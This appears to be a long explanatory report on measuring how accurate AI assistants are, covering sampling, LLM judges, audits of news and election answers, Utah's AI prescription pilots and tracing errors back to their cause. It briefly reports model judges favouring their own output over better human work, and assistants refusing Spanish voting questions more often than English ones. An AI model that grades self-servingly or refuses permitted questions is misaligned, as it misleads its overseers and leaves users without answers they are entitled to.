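NIST's "faithfulness" probe tests whether the document supports the answer. Wallat and colleagues use the word to mean that the agent relied on the document, which the probe does not test. A bank that buys a tool with a "faithfulness score" should therefore ask the seller which of the two it measures.

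The completeness and sufficiency probes catch errors that a simple comparison of facts can miss. NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* (2026), slides from an April webinar, gives the example of a report in which a source's "suggests" becomes "proves". But the probes examine citations, so a sentence without one gets no verdict. NIST plans further probes for whole sections, including one for coverage.

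NIST chose a fixed collection of documents so that the documents define which answers are correct and search failures cannot distort the measurement. In the slides' example, an open-weight model writes about computer memory using a single textbook. Using a fixed collection is sensible for testing the probes, but it removes the step where the mortgage answer went wrong. If the bank's trusted collection still contained version 3 of the policy, the £20,000 figure could pass all three probes. The bank would also need someone to keep the collection current and record when each document was valid.

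An operator can run the probes after the agent has finished or while it is still working. If they run during the work, the agent can use the verdicts to correct its draft, and the audit trail should include the rejected drafts.

In April, NIST still listed measuring the improvement in accuracy and grounding as a next step. The audit trail is useful even without that measurement, because a human reviewer can open the cited passage, read the probe's reasons and disagree.

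### News answers in 14 languages

In the EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries manually tested AI assistants they did not control. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches by their audiences, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its reporting where possible, started a new conversation for every question, and saved the text and links of each answer.

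Journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They assessed accuracy (including direct quotations), sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and unsupported editorial comment. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Project teams checked the evidence for every significant problem.

In the study, 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 per cent, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent. At least about 11 per cent of all answers (31 minus 20) therefore had a significant sourcing problem but no significant accuracy problem. These answers were broadly accurate, but a reader could not have confirmed them from the sources given.

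| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the overall result, so the average of 45 per cent describes none of the four products well. Results also varied by question. 47 per cent of answers about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The EBU suggests that assistants do worst on stories in which the facts change quickly. A bank should likewise expect more problems in answers about this month's interest rates than in answers about how a mortgage works.

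The broadcasters did not choose questions to trick the assistants, and they removed the technical blocks that some broadcasters use to stop AI companies from accessing their articles. They also had to fix the questions well in advance, which left out many breaking stories. These conditions probably made the task easier. But the assistants were told which broadcaster to use, an instruction few people give a chatbot, and this may have produced sourcing errors that ordinary users would not see. The graders worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism among the four products but could not remove a general bias against them.

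The figures describe products from the middle of 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models. In the BBC's own part of the research, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51 to 37 per cent since an earlier round. The method is less dated than the figures, but it takes a lot of labour, with 271 journalists each grading about eleven answers.

### Seven chatbots and the rules for voting

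Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, commissioned a much larger audit before the November 2026 midterm elections. Its founder presents interim results in Gardner, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Researchers copied questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 closely contested races.

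In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Reporting both figures is a simple way to weigh errors by consequence. The mortgage bank could do the same by separately counting answers that would cost a customer money.

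Products again differed widely. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. The assistants refused or failed to answer 32 per cent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English. An accuracy rate based only on the answers given would miss this difference. Gardner's rates are harder to assess than the EBU's because its announcement omits the size of the October sample and the grading procedure, leaving the full methodology for a final report.

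The 13.9 per cent also covers only what the answers stated. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study that also counted incomplete answers and found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap between them does not measure how common omissions are, but other results suggest that omissions are common. In Schaul and Duncan's test, the chatbots failed to give the congressional district for an address 48 per cent of the time. States United Democracy Center, a group that supports state election officials, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers from autumn 2025 and the following winter and found that fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website.

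Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive during the nonprofit's test because part of it used the company's developer interface, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). The nonprofit replied that it had obtained comparable results through the website.

Anthropic's objection is plausible in principle. Proof News found in earlier tests that a company's chatbot and its developer interface could give quite different answers even though both used the same model, because companies add safeguards to the chatbot. A paired test could settle whether this affected the voting results. Researchers would put each question to the chatbot and the developer interface on the same day, with the same wording and web search switched on in both, and grade the answers without knowing which one produced them.

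An auditor has to record what was tested as carefully as the answers. This includes the product, how it was accessed, the model identifier if the provider discloses one, the system prompt, whether search was on, the exact question, the language, the date and any earlier conversation. If a bank tests its own assistant through an internal tool that lacks the customer website's instructions or document search, it measures the accuracy of a system that no customer uses.

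Outside auditors sometimes can't fill in every field. The EBU study lists GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model at the time and 2.5 Flash as Gemini's. For Copilot and Perplexity, it lists only that the free versions ran on a default setting and offered no choice of model.

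## How can accuracy be measured over millions of answers?

Suppose a bank's AI assistant gives a million mortgage answers a month. If each answer takes a loan officer ten minutes to check, checking them all would take about 167,000 hours. The bank can't do that, but it can estimate the assistant's error rate, the share of answers that are wrong, by checking a much smaller random sample. It doesn't need traces, because officers can check each sampled answer against the bank's records. They do need a fixed rule for when a whole answer counts as wrong, such as when the records contradict at least one of its claims.

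### A random sample of 1,475 answers

In a random sample, every answer given that month has the same chance of selection, whatever its subject, language or time of day. The number needed depends on the expected error rate p and the margin d that the bank will accept:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. For an error rate of 4 per cent and a margin of one percentage point, n is 3.84 × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.0001, or about 1,475. If the officers find 59 wrong answers among 1,475, the bank can report a rate between 3 and 5 per cent, or 30,000 to 50,000 wrong answers a month. If the bank repeated the exercise many times, about 95 per cent of the ranges it calculated would contain the true rate. Halving the margin requires four times as many answers, about 5,900.

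The total number of answers is not in the formula and makes almost no difference unless the sample is a large share of the total, so a bank giving a million answers a day would need the same sample of 1,475.

A random sample can contain no errors even when many answers are wrong. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, 300 random answers would all be right with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 answers can rule out rates much above 1 per cent, but a rate of 1 per cent would still mean 10,000 wrong answers a month. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after a sample with no errors is three divided by the number of answers checked. To rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent, the officers would have to check about 3,000 answers and find no errors.

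### Rare errors that cost customers money

Suppose 20,000 of the month's answers quote a sum that a customer may act on, such as how much she can repay without a charge. A simple random sample of 1,475 would include only about 30 of them. If three were wrong, the bank would estimate the error rate for these answers at about 10 per cent, with a margin of error of about eleven points.

Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the answers into groups and sampling each separately. The table below shows invented results for the same total of 1,475.

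| Group | Answers in the month | Graded | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes a sum to pay | 20,000 | 600 | 60 | 10%, ± 2.4 points |
| All others | 980,000 | 875 | 35 | 4%, ± 1.3 points |

To get the overall rate, the bank must weight each group's error rate by its share of all answers: 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 4, or about 4.1 per cent. Dividing the 95 errors by 1,475 would overstate the rate, at 6.4 per cent, because risky answers make up a far larger share of the sample than of the month's answers. Sampling more of the risky answers gives a better figure for them but slightly widens the overall margin, from 1.0 to 1.3 points.

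The bank has to form the groups using information it has before anyone grades the answers. With only the text, it can group answers by topic, by language or by whether they contain a sum. With traces, it could also set apart the runs in which a look-up failed or the conversation was compacted, where errors are probably more common.

Customer complaints are a biased sample of wrong answers, though they may cost less to collect. A customer who is told that she may repay £5,000, when the limit is £10,000, will probably never find out, while one who pays a £300 charge because of a wrong answer will notice, perhaps months later. If one wrong answer in 200 led to a complaint, 40,000 wrong answers would produce 200 complaints, and that number could halve simply because the complaints form had become harder to find. The bank should still read complaints, since they can reveal a kind of error that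 should have its own group in the next sample.

### Model judges and their errors

NIST's probes are model judges, which are language models that grade the output of another model or agent. Such a judge can read all million answers, and two figures describe how often it errs. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of right answers it passes. Suppose the bank's judge has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, and the assistant's true error rate is 4 per cent.

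| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 32,000 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Right answers | 48,000 | 912,000 | 960,000 |
| Total | 80,000 | 920,000 | 1,000,000 |

The judge flags 8 per cent of answers, twice the true error rate, and 60 per cent of its flags are false alarms. Right answers are so much more common than wrong ones that the small share of them the judge flags by mistake outnumbers the errors it catches.

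The flagged share is the sum of the two kinds of flag: sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the bank, this is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.03 / 0.75, which is 4 per cent. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval. That paper uses "sensitivity" for the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, the reverse of its meaning here, so a bank comparing judges should check which definition each supplier uses.

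With this judge, the uncorrected flagged share is too high when the true error rate is below 20 per cent and too low when it is above. It also makes improvements look smaller. If the bank cut its error rate from 4 to 2 per cent, the flagged share would fall only from 8 to 6.5 per cent.

When errors are rare, a small mistake in the judge's estimated specificity can change the corrected error rate a lot. If the specificity were 93 per cent, the same 8 per cent of flags would imply a true error rate of about 1.4 per cent, and at 97 per cent it would imply 6.5 per cent. Below 92 per cent, the formula gives a negative rate. Officers would have to grade about 456 right answers and count how many the judge passed to measure its specificity to within two percentage points. Even then, the true error rate could lie anywhere between 1.4 and 6.5 per cent.

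Sensitivity matters less here, since lowering it from 80 to 70 per cent raises the estimate only from 4 to 4.6 per cent. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend first grading a few right and wrong answers, then dividing the remaining effort between the two kinds according to the judge's apparent mistakes. Under their approximate rule, this bank would test its judge on about six right answers for every wrong one.

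In simulations with 200 human-graded answers, the corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95 per cent of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes on which of two chatbot answers is better, the corrected intervals were just as reliable but 18 to 27 points wide.

An operator that has people available to test the judge could instead have them grade answers to estimate the error rate directly. Lee and colleagues work out when using the judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human grades would alone. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested did, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, a weaker judge did. When the assistant is usually right, a judge must be very accurate to improve on human grades. At an error rate of 4 per cent, a judge that is equally good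 at recognising right and wrong answers would need to grade nearly 97 per cent of each correctly.

### Combining many machine grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses human grades to estimate the error rate and machine grades to make that estimate more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced the method for fields such as astronomy and genomics, where measurements are expensive and predictions are cheap. In the notation of this example, the estimate is

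error rate = H + λ(F − Fₕ)

H is the share of the human-graded sample that people found wrong, Fₕ is the share of the same sample that the judge flagged, and F is the share of all the other answers that the judge flagged. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the machine grades count.

Suppose people grade 1,475 random answers and find 65 wrong, or 4.4 per cent. The judge flags 8.6 per cent of those answers and 8.0 per cent of the month's other answers. Since the sample has a larger share of flagged answers, it probably has a larger share of wrong ones too. With λ at 0.39, the formula lowers the estimate to 4.4 + 0.39 × (8.0 − 8.6), or about 4.2 per cent.

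The judge can be biased without biasing the result. If it flags too many answers, it does so in both the sample and the rest, and the excess cancels out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, a 2026 paper on such evaluations, notes that this holds for any fixed λ.

The original method sets λ to 1. *PPI++* (2023) points out that this can make the intervals wider than those from the human grades alone if the predictions are poor. *PPI++* instead chooses λ from the data, so that a weak judge has little effect on the estimate. The table compares the options for the bank's judge, assuming a true error rate of 4 per cent and the same 1,475 human-graded answers each time.

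| Method | Expected result | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags, uncorrected | 8% | ± 0.05 points |
| Human grades alone | 4% | ± 1.0 |
| Flags corrected for sensitivity and specificity | 4% | ± 1.6 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 4% | ± 1.2 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.39 | 4% | ± 0.8 |

The raw flags have by far the smallest margin, but they give the only wrong result. The best combination saves about 430 of the 1,475 human checks that the bank would otherwise need for a one-point margin, which is useful but modest for a million machine grades. Running the judge on only 20,000 answers would save nearly as many checks, because the human grades are already the main source of uncertainty at that point.

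Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumptions about how the predictions arise, but they do assume that the human-graded answers are representative of the rest. If the bank's officers grade only complaints, or only daytime conversations in English, the formula will correct for the judge's errors on those cases rather than on all of them.

The bank can give some answers a higher chance of being checked than others, as long as it knows each answer's chance and weights the results accordingly. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several machine graders with different costs, and assigns more of the human grading to cases where the machine grades leave the most uncertainty. The bank's officers might check a larger share of answers about joint mortgages, where the judge's grades are often uncertain, than of answers about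 branch opening hours.

### When a judge favours one model over another

Banks also use judges to compare systems, for example to decide whether to replace the April model with a newer one. This is riskier than measuring one system, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges grade answers to exam questions whose correct answers were known. The graded answers came from two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5.

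In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other model, but the raw grades of one judge, Mistral Large, showed it as 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with a single shared estimate of the judge's sensitivity and specificity widened the gap to 33 points, still in the wrong direction. The confidence interval excluded zero, so a reader would have had no warning that the direction was wrong. *PPI++*, with separate human grades for each model, got the direction right but estimated the gap at 14.9 points, and its interval also missed the true value.

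The trouble was visible beforehand in Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random. The bank's judge scores 0.75, while Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies every mistake in the estimates. Fiedler asks anyone who reports a judge's results to state the sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and to weaken the claim if J is low or differs between models. Raw grades can mislead even when these values look acceptable, as they did in mathematics, where the grades showed a clear difference between the two models although they were almost equally accurate.

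A judge may also prefer its own writing. The research group Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks from its own work, and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that they preferred their own output to better work by people. A bank that uses the same model to answer and to judge should therefore expect some errors to pass. Choosing a judge from another company may help, but whether two models are related does not reliably predict the bias. Fiedler's other judge, Gemma 4, also underrated the answers of its predecessor, Gemma 3, relative to Qwen's. To learn how its own judge behaves, the bank has to compare the judge's grades with human grades, separately for each model it considers.

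### Human reviewers make mistakes too

All these corrections treat human grades as the truth. Lee and colleagues state this assumption, specifying that people either agree or settle their differences by a rule fixed in advance. But loan officers may disagree about whether an answer that omits the early-repayment charge is wrong or just brief. If officers miss 10 per cent of wrong answers and fail 2 per cent of right ones, an assistant with a true error rate of 4 per cent will appear to have a rate of about 5.5 per cent.

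The bank can estimate how much this matters by having two officers grade some of the same answers independently, with a third settling disagreements. The raw agreement rate is a poor measure because, when 96 per cent of answers are right, an officer who approves everything without reading it agrees with a perfect colleague 96 per cent of the time. The bank should look separately at the answers that at least one officer marked wrong.

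Tired reviewers are more likely to approve answers carelessly. Only about one in 115 of the 920,000 answers that the judge passes is wrong, so an officer who reads them carefully will rarely find an error. Reviewing all 80,000 flagged answers would occupy more than 80 people full-time, and they would learn that most flags are false. People also tend to accept what a machine suggests (automation bias), and a fluent answer with an exact figure gives them little reason to doubt it.

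Officers can guard against this by working out the customer's allowance before they see what the assistant told her. The bank can also mix known errors into the officers' work, for example by changing a correct "five per cent" to "ten per cent". If they catch 30 of 40 planted errors, their sensitivity is about 75 per cent, give or take 13 points, and the bank should treat their count of real errors as too low. Planted errors must be as hard to spot as real ones, or they will make the officers look better than they are.

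### Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the pilot as having three stages of physician review. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne.

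For the first 100 patients, physicians must approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. From then until the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes this review as weekly, whereas ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as promising a 10 per cent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician.

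The table shows what finding no errors at each stage would prove, assuming one prescription per patient and reviewers who catch every error. The precision of the last stage depends on the number of prescriptions a month, which nobody knows yet, so the figure of 1,000 is invented.

| Stage | Prescriptions reviewed | Highest error rate still plausible after no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | 100 | 3% |
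| Review afterwards | 400 more | 0.7%, or 0.6% for all 500 together |
| Monthly 10 per cent sample | 100 of 1,000 | About 3% for each month |

The first stage protects patients well because a physician can stop a bad prescription, but it gives weak evidence about the system's error rate. The second stage gives better evidence but protects patients less, because a patient may already be using the wrong cream when the physician reads the case. In the last stage, if ten of 1,000 prescriptions in a month were wrong, a 10 per cent sample would have about a 35 per cent chance of containing none of them. If reviewers catch only three in four errors, every limit in the table rises by a third.

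ABC News reports that to move to the next stage, the company must reach 95 per cent agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and obtain the state's written approval. Nolla Health says clinicians have agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations so far, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. But 100 patients are too few to measure agreement precisely. A system with a true agreement rate of 96 per cent would miss the target by chance about one time in five, and one with a true rate of 92 per cent would meet it almost one time in five. The absence of serious adverse events is even weaker evidence, because if one patient in 1,000 had such an event, the first 500 would probably include none.

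Agreement is also hard to interpret without knowing how often physicians agree with one another. In the state's earlier pilot, a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with this system as often as with each other. This could mean that the AI is about as good as a clinician or, if the reviewers saw its recommendation before forming their own view, that they deferred to it. Nolla Health says two physicians will independently review each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions, which would let the state measure how often they differ.

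Utah has reported the severity of Doctronic's errors as well as their number. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that, after about three months, every reported disagreement between the system and its supervising clinicians fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Doctronic supplied those analyses, and the state has since added outside validation of the reported data.

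The Doctronic pilot also shows that a sample can be large enough overall but contain too few cases of some kinds. The pilot covers 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the original plan, in which physicians would review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Finding no errors in the first 250 would put the overall error rate below about 1.2 per cent, but some kinds of drug might appear only a few times. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has changed the rule so that each group of medications must reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance. This is stratified sampling, and the bank could similarly require separate evidence for repayment sums before it let officers stop checking them.

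### How long a result lasts

A measured error rate applies to the answers in the period sampled. It is evidence about later answers only while the assistant, its documents and its users stay much the same.

When the bank changes its model, it needs new human grades, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity can differ sharply between models, as Fiedler's results show. If the bank changes the judge instead, it needs no new human grades, because it can run the new judge on answers that people have already graded. It can also rerun the existing judge on those answers regularly to notice if the provider has altered it.

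A change in the documents can mislead both the assistant and the judge. Suppose the bank lowers its repayment limit but the search index keeps the old policy, and the assistant's error rate rises from 4 to 10 per cent. If the judge has the new policy and is as sensitive to these errors as to others, the share of answers it flags will rise from 8 to 12.5 per cent. The correction for sensitivity and specificity will then correctly give an error rate of 10 per cent. Prediction-powered inference with the old human grades and λ at 0.39 would give only 5.8 per cent, because those grades were collected when the assistant made fewer mistakes. Lee and colleagues found the same difference in simulations where accuracy changed but the judge's behaviour did not. Their correction stayed unbiased, while prediction-powered inference became biased.

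Neither method works if the judge uses the same outdated index. The judge will treat the new errors as correct answers and flag only 5 per cent of them, so the flagged share will stay at 8 per cent while the true error rate more than doubles. Detecting the problem would require a fresh sample graded by people who have the current policy.

The overall error rate can change because users ask different questions, even if the software stays the same. In the stratified example, answers that quote a sum were wrong 10 per cent of the time and made up 2 per cent of all answers. If savings rates fell and many customers wanted to repay early, such answers might rise to 20 per cent of the total. The overall error rate would then rise from 4.1 to 5.2 per cent, even if the assistant's error rate for each kind of question were unchanged.

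For these reasons, the bank would do better to grade 50 random answers every day than 1,500 once a year. If the error rate doubled from 4 to 8 per cent, the expected number of errors in a week's 350 graded answers would rise from 14 to 28, and 28 errors would almost never occur by chance at the old rate. A rise from 4 to 5 per cent would be much harder to detect, because it would add only about 15 errors to the 60 expected in a month. The bank might need several months of grades to be confident that the error rate had changed.

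## When an answer is wrong, can the cause be found?

On 9 June the bank's assistant tells a customer that the five-year fixed rate is 4.2 per cent. A loan officer checks the rate register and confirms that the bank withdrew that rate on 1 June and now charges 4.7 per cent. The right repair depends on what caused the error. If the search index still holds the May rate sheet, someone must replace it, but that would not help if the model misread the June sheet.

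### Six rival causes

The assistant can search the bank's rate sheets and call a live rate service. At least six faults could have produced the wrong rate.

| Cause | What would have happened | Evidence that would show it | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated document | The index held only the May sheet | Version returned; contents of the index that day | Poor search |
| Poor search | The index held both sheets, but the search returned May's | Version returned; contents of the index that day | Outdated document |
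| Misread passage | The search returned the June sheet, which lists 4.2 as withdrawn, and the model quoted it | Version or text of the passage | Outdated document |
| Failed tool | The rate service timed out, and the software used a copy from May | The failed call; the age of the copy | A working service with an old rate |
| Bad instruction | The prompt template included a sample answer with 4.2 in it | Full text of the template | Model invention |
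| Model invention | 4.2 appeared nowhere in the text the model received | Full text of every model call | Bad instruction |

An investigator with a complete trace can start by searching for "4.2" in everything the model received. If the figure isn't there, the model took it from its training or made it up. If it appears once, the investigator can follow it back to the step that brought it in.

Gaps in the trace make some causes impossible to tell apart. If the trace identifies the rate sheet but omits its version and text, the bank cannot tell whether the agent read the May sheet correctly or misread the June sheet. Recording the version would settle that, but if it was the May sheet, the bank still could not tell whether the June sheet was missing from the index or the search failed to return it.

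Standard lists of agent errors can also lead auditors to the wrong cause. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) has categories for poor retrieval, misread tool output, service errors and invented content, but none for an outdated document that the agent read correctly. Anyone who used this list to classify the mortgage error would have to blame the agent for a fault in the bank's document management.

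Sometimes no agent wrote the answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes 25 runs of Magentic-One, a system of cooperating agents, in which the model provider's content filter rejected a request. The experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The existing labels attributed all 25 failures to an agent. If the bank's website shows a stored reply when the assistant fails, an investigator should check whether the wrong answer was that reply before examining the model.

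### Counterfactual replay

Suppose 4.2 appears in both the May rate sheet and the prompt template. The trace shows two possible sources but not which one affected the answer. To test this, an engineer can use counterfactual replay, which means changing one step of the stored run, keeping the rest fixed and running it again. Because answers also vary by chance, the engineer repeats each version many times and compares the error rates. The results in the table are invented.

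| Change to the stored run | Wrong answers in 50 reruns |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| June sheet replaces May sheet | 3 |
| Template loses its sample answer | 45 |

Here the May sheet caused most of the errors. The sample answer made no detectable difference, though 50 reruns are too few to rule out a small one. This comparison needs the unchanged reruns. If only five of them had been wrong, the original error would have been largely due to chance, and a single rerun after a useless repair would have had a 90 per cent chance of being right.

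Keeping the rest fixed is harder when later steps depend on the one that changes. Suppose the customer also asked for the monthly payment on £200,000 over 25 years, and the assistant sent 4.2 per cent to a calculator, which returned £1,078. If the engineer corrects the rate sheet but keeps the calculator's stored result, the assistant may still quote £1,078 instead of £1,134. Correcting the stored result would fix the payment, so the replay would wrongly identify the calculator as the cause, even though it calculated correctly from the rate it received.

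The engineer can instead let the agent redo everything after the repaired step. The agent would then send 4.7 per cent to the calculator, but with this method the engineer can blame a step that is too early. If the engineer "repairs" a harmless account look-up that came before the search, the agent will search again and may find the June sheet this time, so the look-up will seem to be the cause. To guard against this, the engineer should also restart the agent from the same point without repairing anything.

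In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) compared the two kinds of replay on agents that answered questions with up to three searches. They altered one fact in the documents from a chosen search, let the agent continue, and tested how well several methods identified that search. The table covers only the runs that ended in a wrong answer.

| Method | First search altered (91 runs) | Second (51) | Third (35) |
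|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the earliest search with too little of the correct answer in its documents | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask a language model to read the trace | 43% | 49% | 57% |
| Replay with later steps fixed | 88% | 59% | Not tested |
| Replay with later steps redone | 92% | 14% | Not tested |

The perfect score in the top row is misleading, because that method always identified the first search as the cause. The fall from 92 to 14 per cent probably has a similar explanation. The researchers tried repairs in order, starting with the first search, and altered only the agent's copy of the documents. When the agent redid its work from the first search, it could find the correct fact in its second search, so the first search was identified as the cause.

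When the second search was altered, replay with later steps fixed did better than the language model, but the difference was not statistically significant. All four methods were also given the correct answer, so Pothuru and colleagues don't consider them ready for live systems, but a bank investigating a confirmed error would have that answer. They also did not do the unchanged reruns, which they list as further work.

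### Several causes, and mistakes that do not matter

Testing one change at a time can miss the causes of an error when each is enough to produce it alone. Suppose the assistant gives the old rate in 46 of 50 unchanged reruns, in 44 of 50 when the engineer supplies the June sheet, and in 45 of 50 when the engineer instead removes the sample answer. Neither repair seems to matter. If the engineer makes both and the count drops to two, either source was enough to produce the error, and fixing only one would have left customers with the wrong rate.

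Some errors also occur only when two or more faults combine. If the rate service timed out and the backup copy was a month old, either a working service or a fresh copy would have prevented the error. Testing each repair by replay would show that it prevents the whole error, so each fault would get full blame and the shares would add up to more than 100 per cent. Calling one fault "the root cause" then means deciding which one the bank should have fixed.

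The earliest mistake in a run may also be harmless. Suppose the assistant first searches for the mortgage under last year's product name and finds nothing. It searches again, gets the June sheet and misreads it. Correcting the first search would only have saved time, so the misreading is the decisive step, meaning the earliest one whose correction would have produced the right answer.

Agents often recover in this way. In the experiment by Pothuru and colleagues, agents still answered correctly in about 70 per cent of cases after the researchers altered the first or second search, but in only 27 per cent after they altered the third. *OrchestraBench* (2026) reports that a Claude agent working through a chain of sums always recovered from tool failures by doing the calculation itself. When the researchers instead put misleading material into its context, every later stage went wrong, and retrying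 reproduced the error. A timeout is easy to see in a trace, but the wrong answer may have come from an outdated rate that looked plausible and triggered no warning.

### How well can software find the faulty step?

Reading traces takes time. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three paid experts annotated 289 failed runs, and that each needed an average of 31 minutes for a run of about 33 steps. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models can do the work.

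The best-known test is Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and experts marked a single step in each as responsible for the failure. The best of the three methods first tried on it found that step in 14.2 per cent of cases, according to Shah and Kathrotia.

In TRAIL, published the same year by Deshpande and colleagues, four annotators marked every error in 148 traces from a research agent and a programming agent, recorded in OpenTelemetry's format. They found 841 errors, or nearly six per trace. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 per cent for identifying both the location and the type of the errors. This score is not comparable with the 14.2 per cent, because TRAIL's models had to find every error rather than the decisive one. It is also a poor guide to current models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro is now several generations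 old.

Newer models do much better on Who&When. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five proprietary models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models found the step responsible for the failure in 43 to 52 per cent of short runs, which averaged nine steps, and in 25 to 39 per cent of long runs, which averaged 29. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82 per cent of the long runs but the right step in only 36 per cent. The percentages imply test sets of only 63 short and 28 long runs, so the gap between the best and worst models on long runs is four runs.

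Scores are much higher on tests with planted faults. To build *Who&When Pro*, researchers replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen step and inserted an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs that then failed, so they know which step was decisive. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to find that step from the words and character sequences in each record, then also trained and tested it on natural failures.

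| Test | Failures | Average steps per run | Correct step found | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | 6,257 planted | 6 | 88.5% | 31% |
| CatchBench | 126 natural | 9 | 37.5% | 12% |
| TraceElephant | 218 natural | 27 | 27.1% | 9% |

Longer runs and fewer training examples explain part of the drop. Planted errors may also differ in style from the text around them, since the program still found 87 per cent of them when Duan and colleagues hid the content words. On agent frameworks missing from its training data, it found 49 per cent of the planted errors, no more than someone would find by always blaming the last step. A bank should therefore test such a tool on its own past errors before relying on it. Even a weak tool can shorten the search, since on CatchBench the marked step was among the program's top three suggestions 78 per cent of the time.

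All the scores on natural failures are valid only if the experts marked the right step, but experts often disagree. The study by In and colleagues used three experts. Of the steps that at least one of them considered a failure, only 16 per cent were marked by all three, and 56 per cent were marked by only one. One expert may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts its decision to write code. The researchers conclude that low scores in earlier tests come from the tests rather than the models.

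That conclusion goes too far, because disagreement among experts cannot explain why a language model found the altered search only about half the time in the experiment by Pothuru and colleagues, where the researchers themselves had chosen which search to alter. But In and colleagues also give useful practical advice to ask models from different companies and rank the steps by how many models choose each one. This produced rankings closer to the experts' than three attempts by any single model did.

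### Following an answer back through its records

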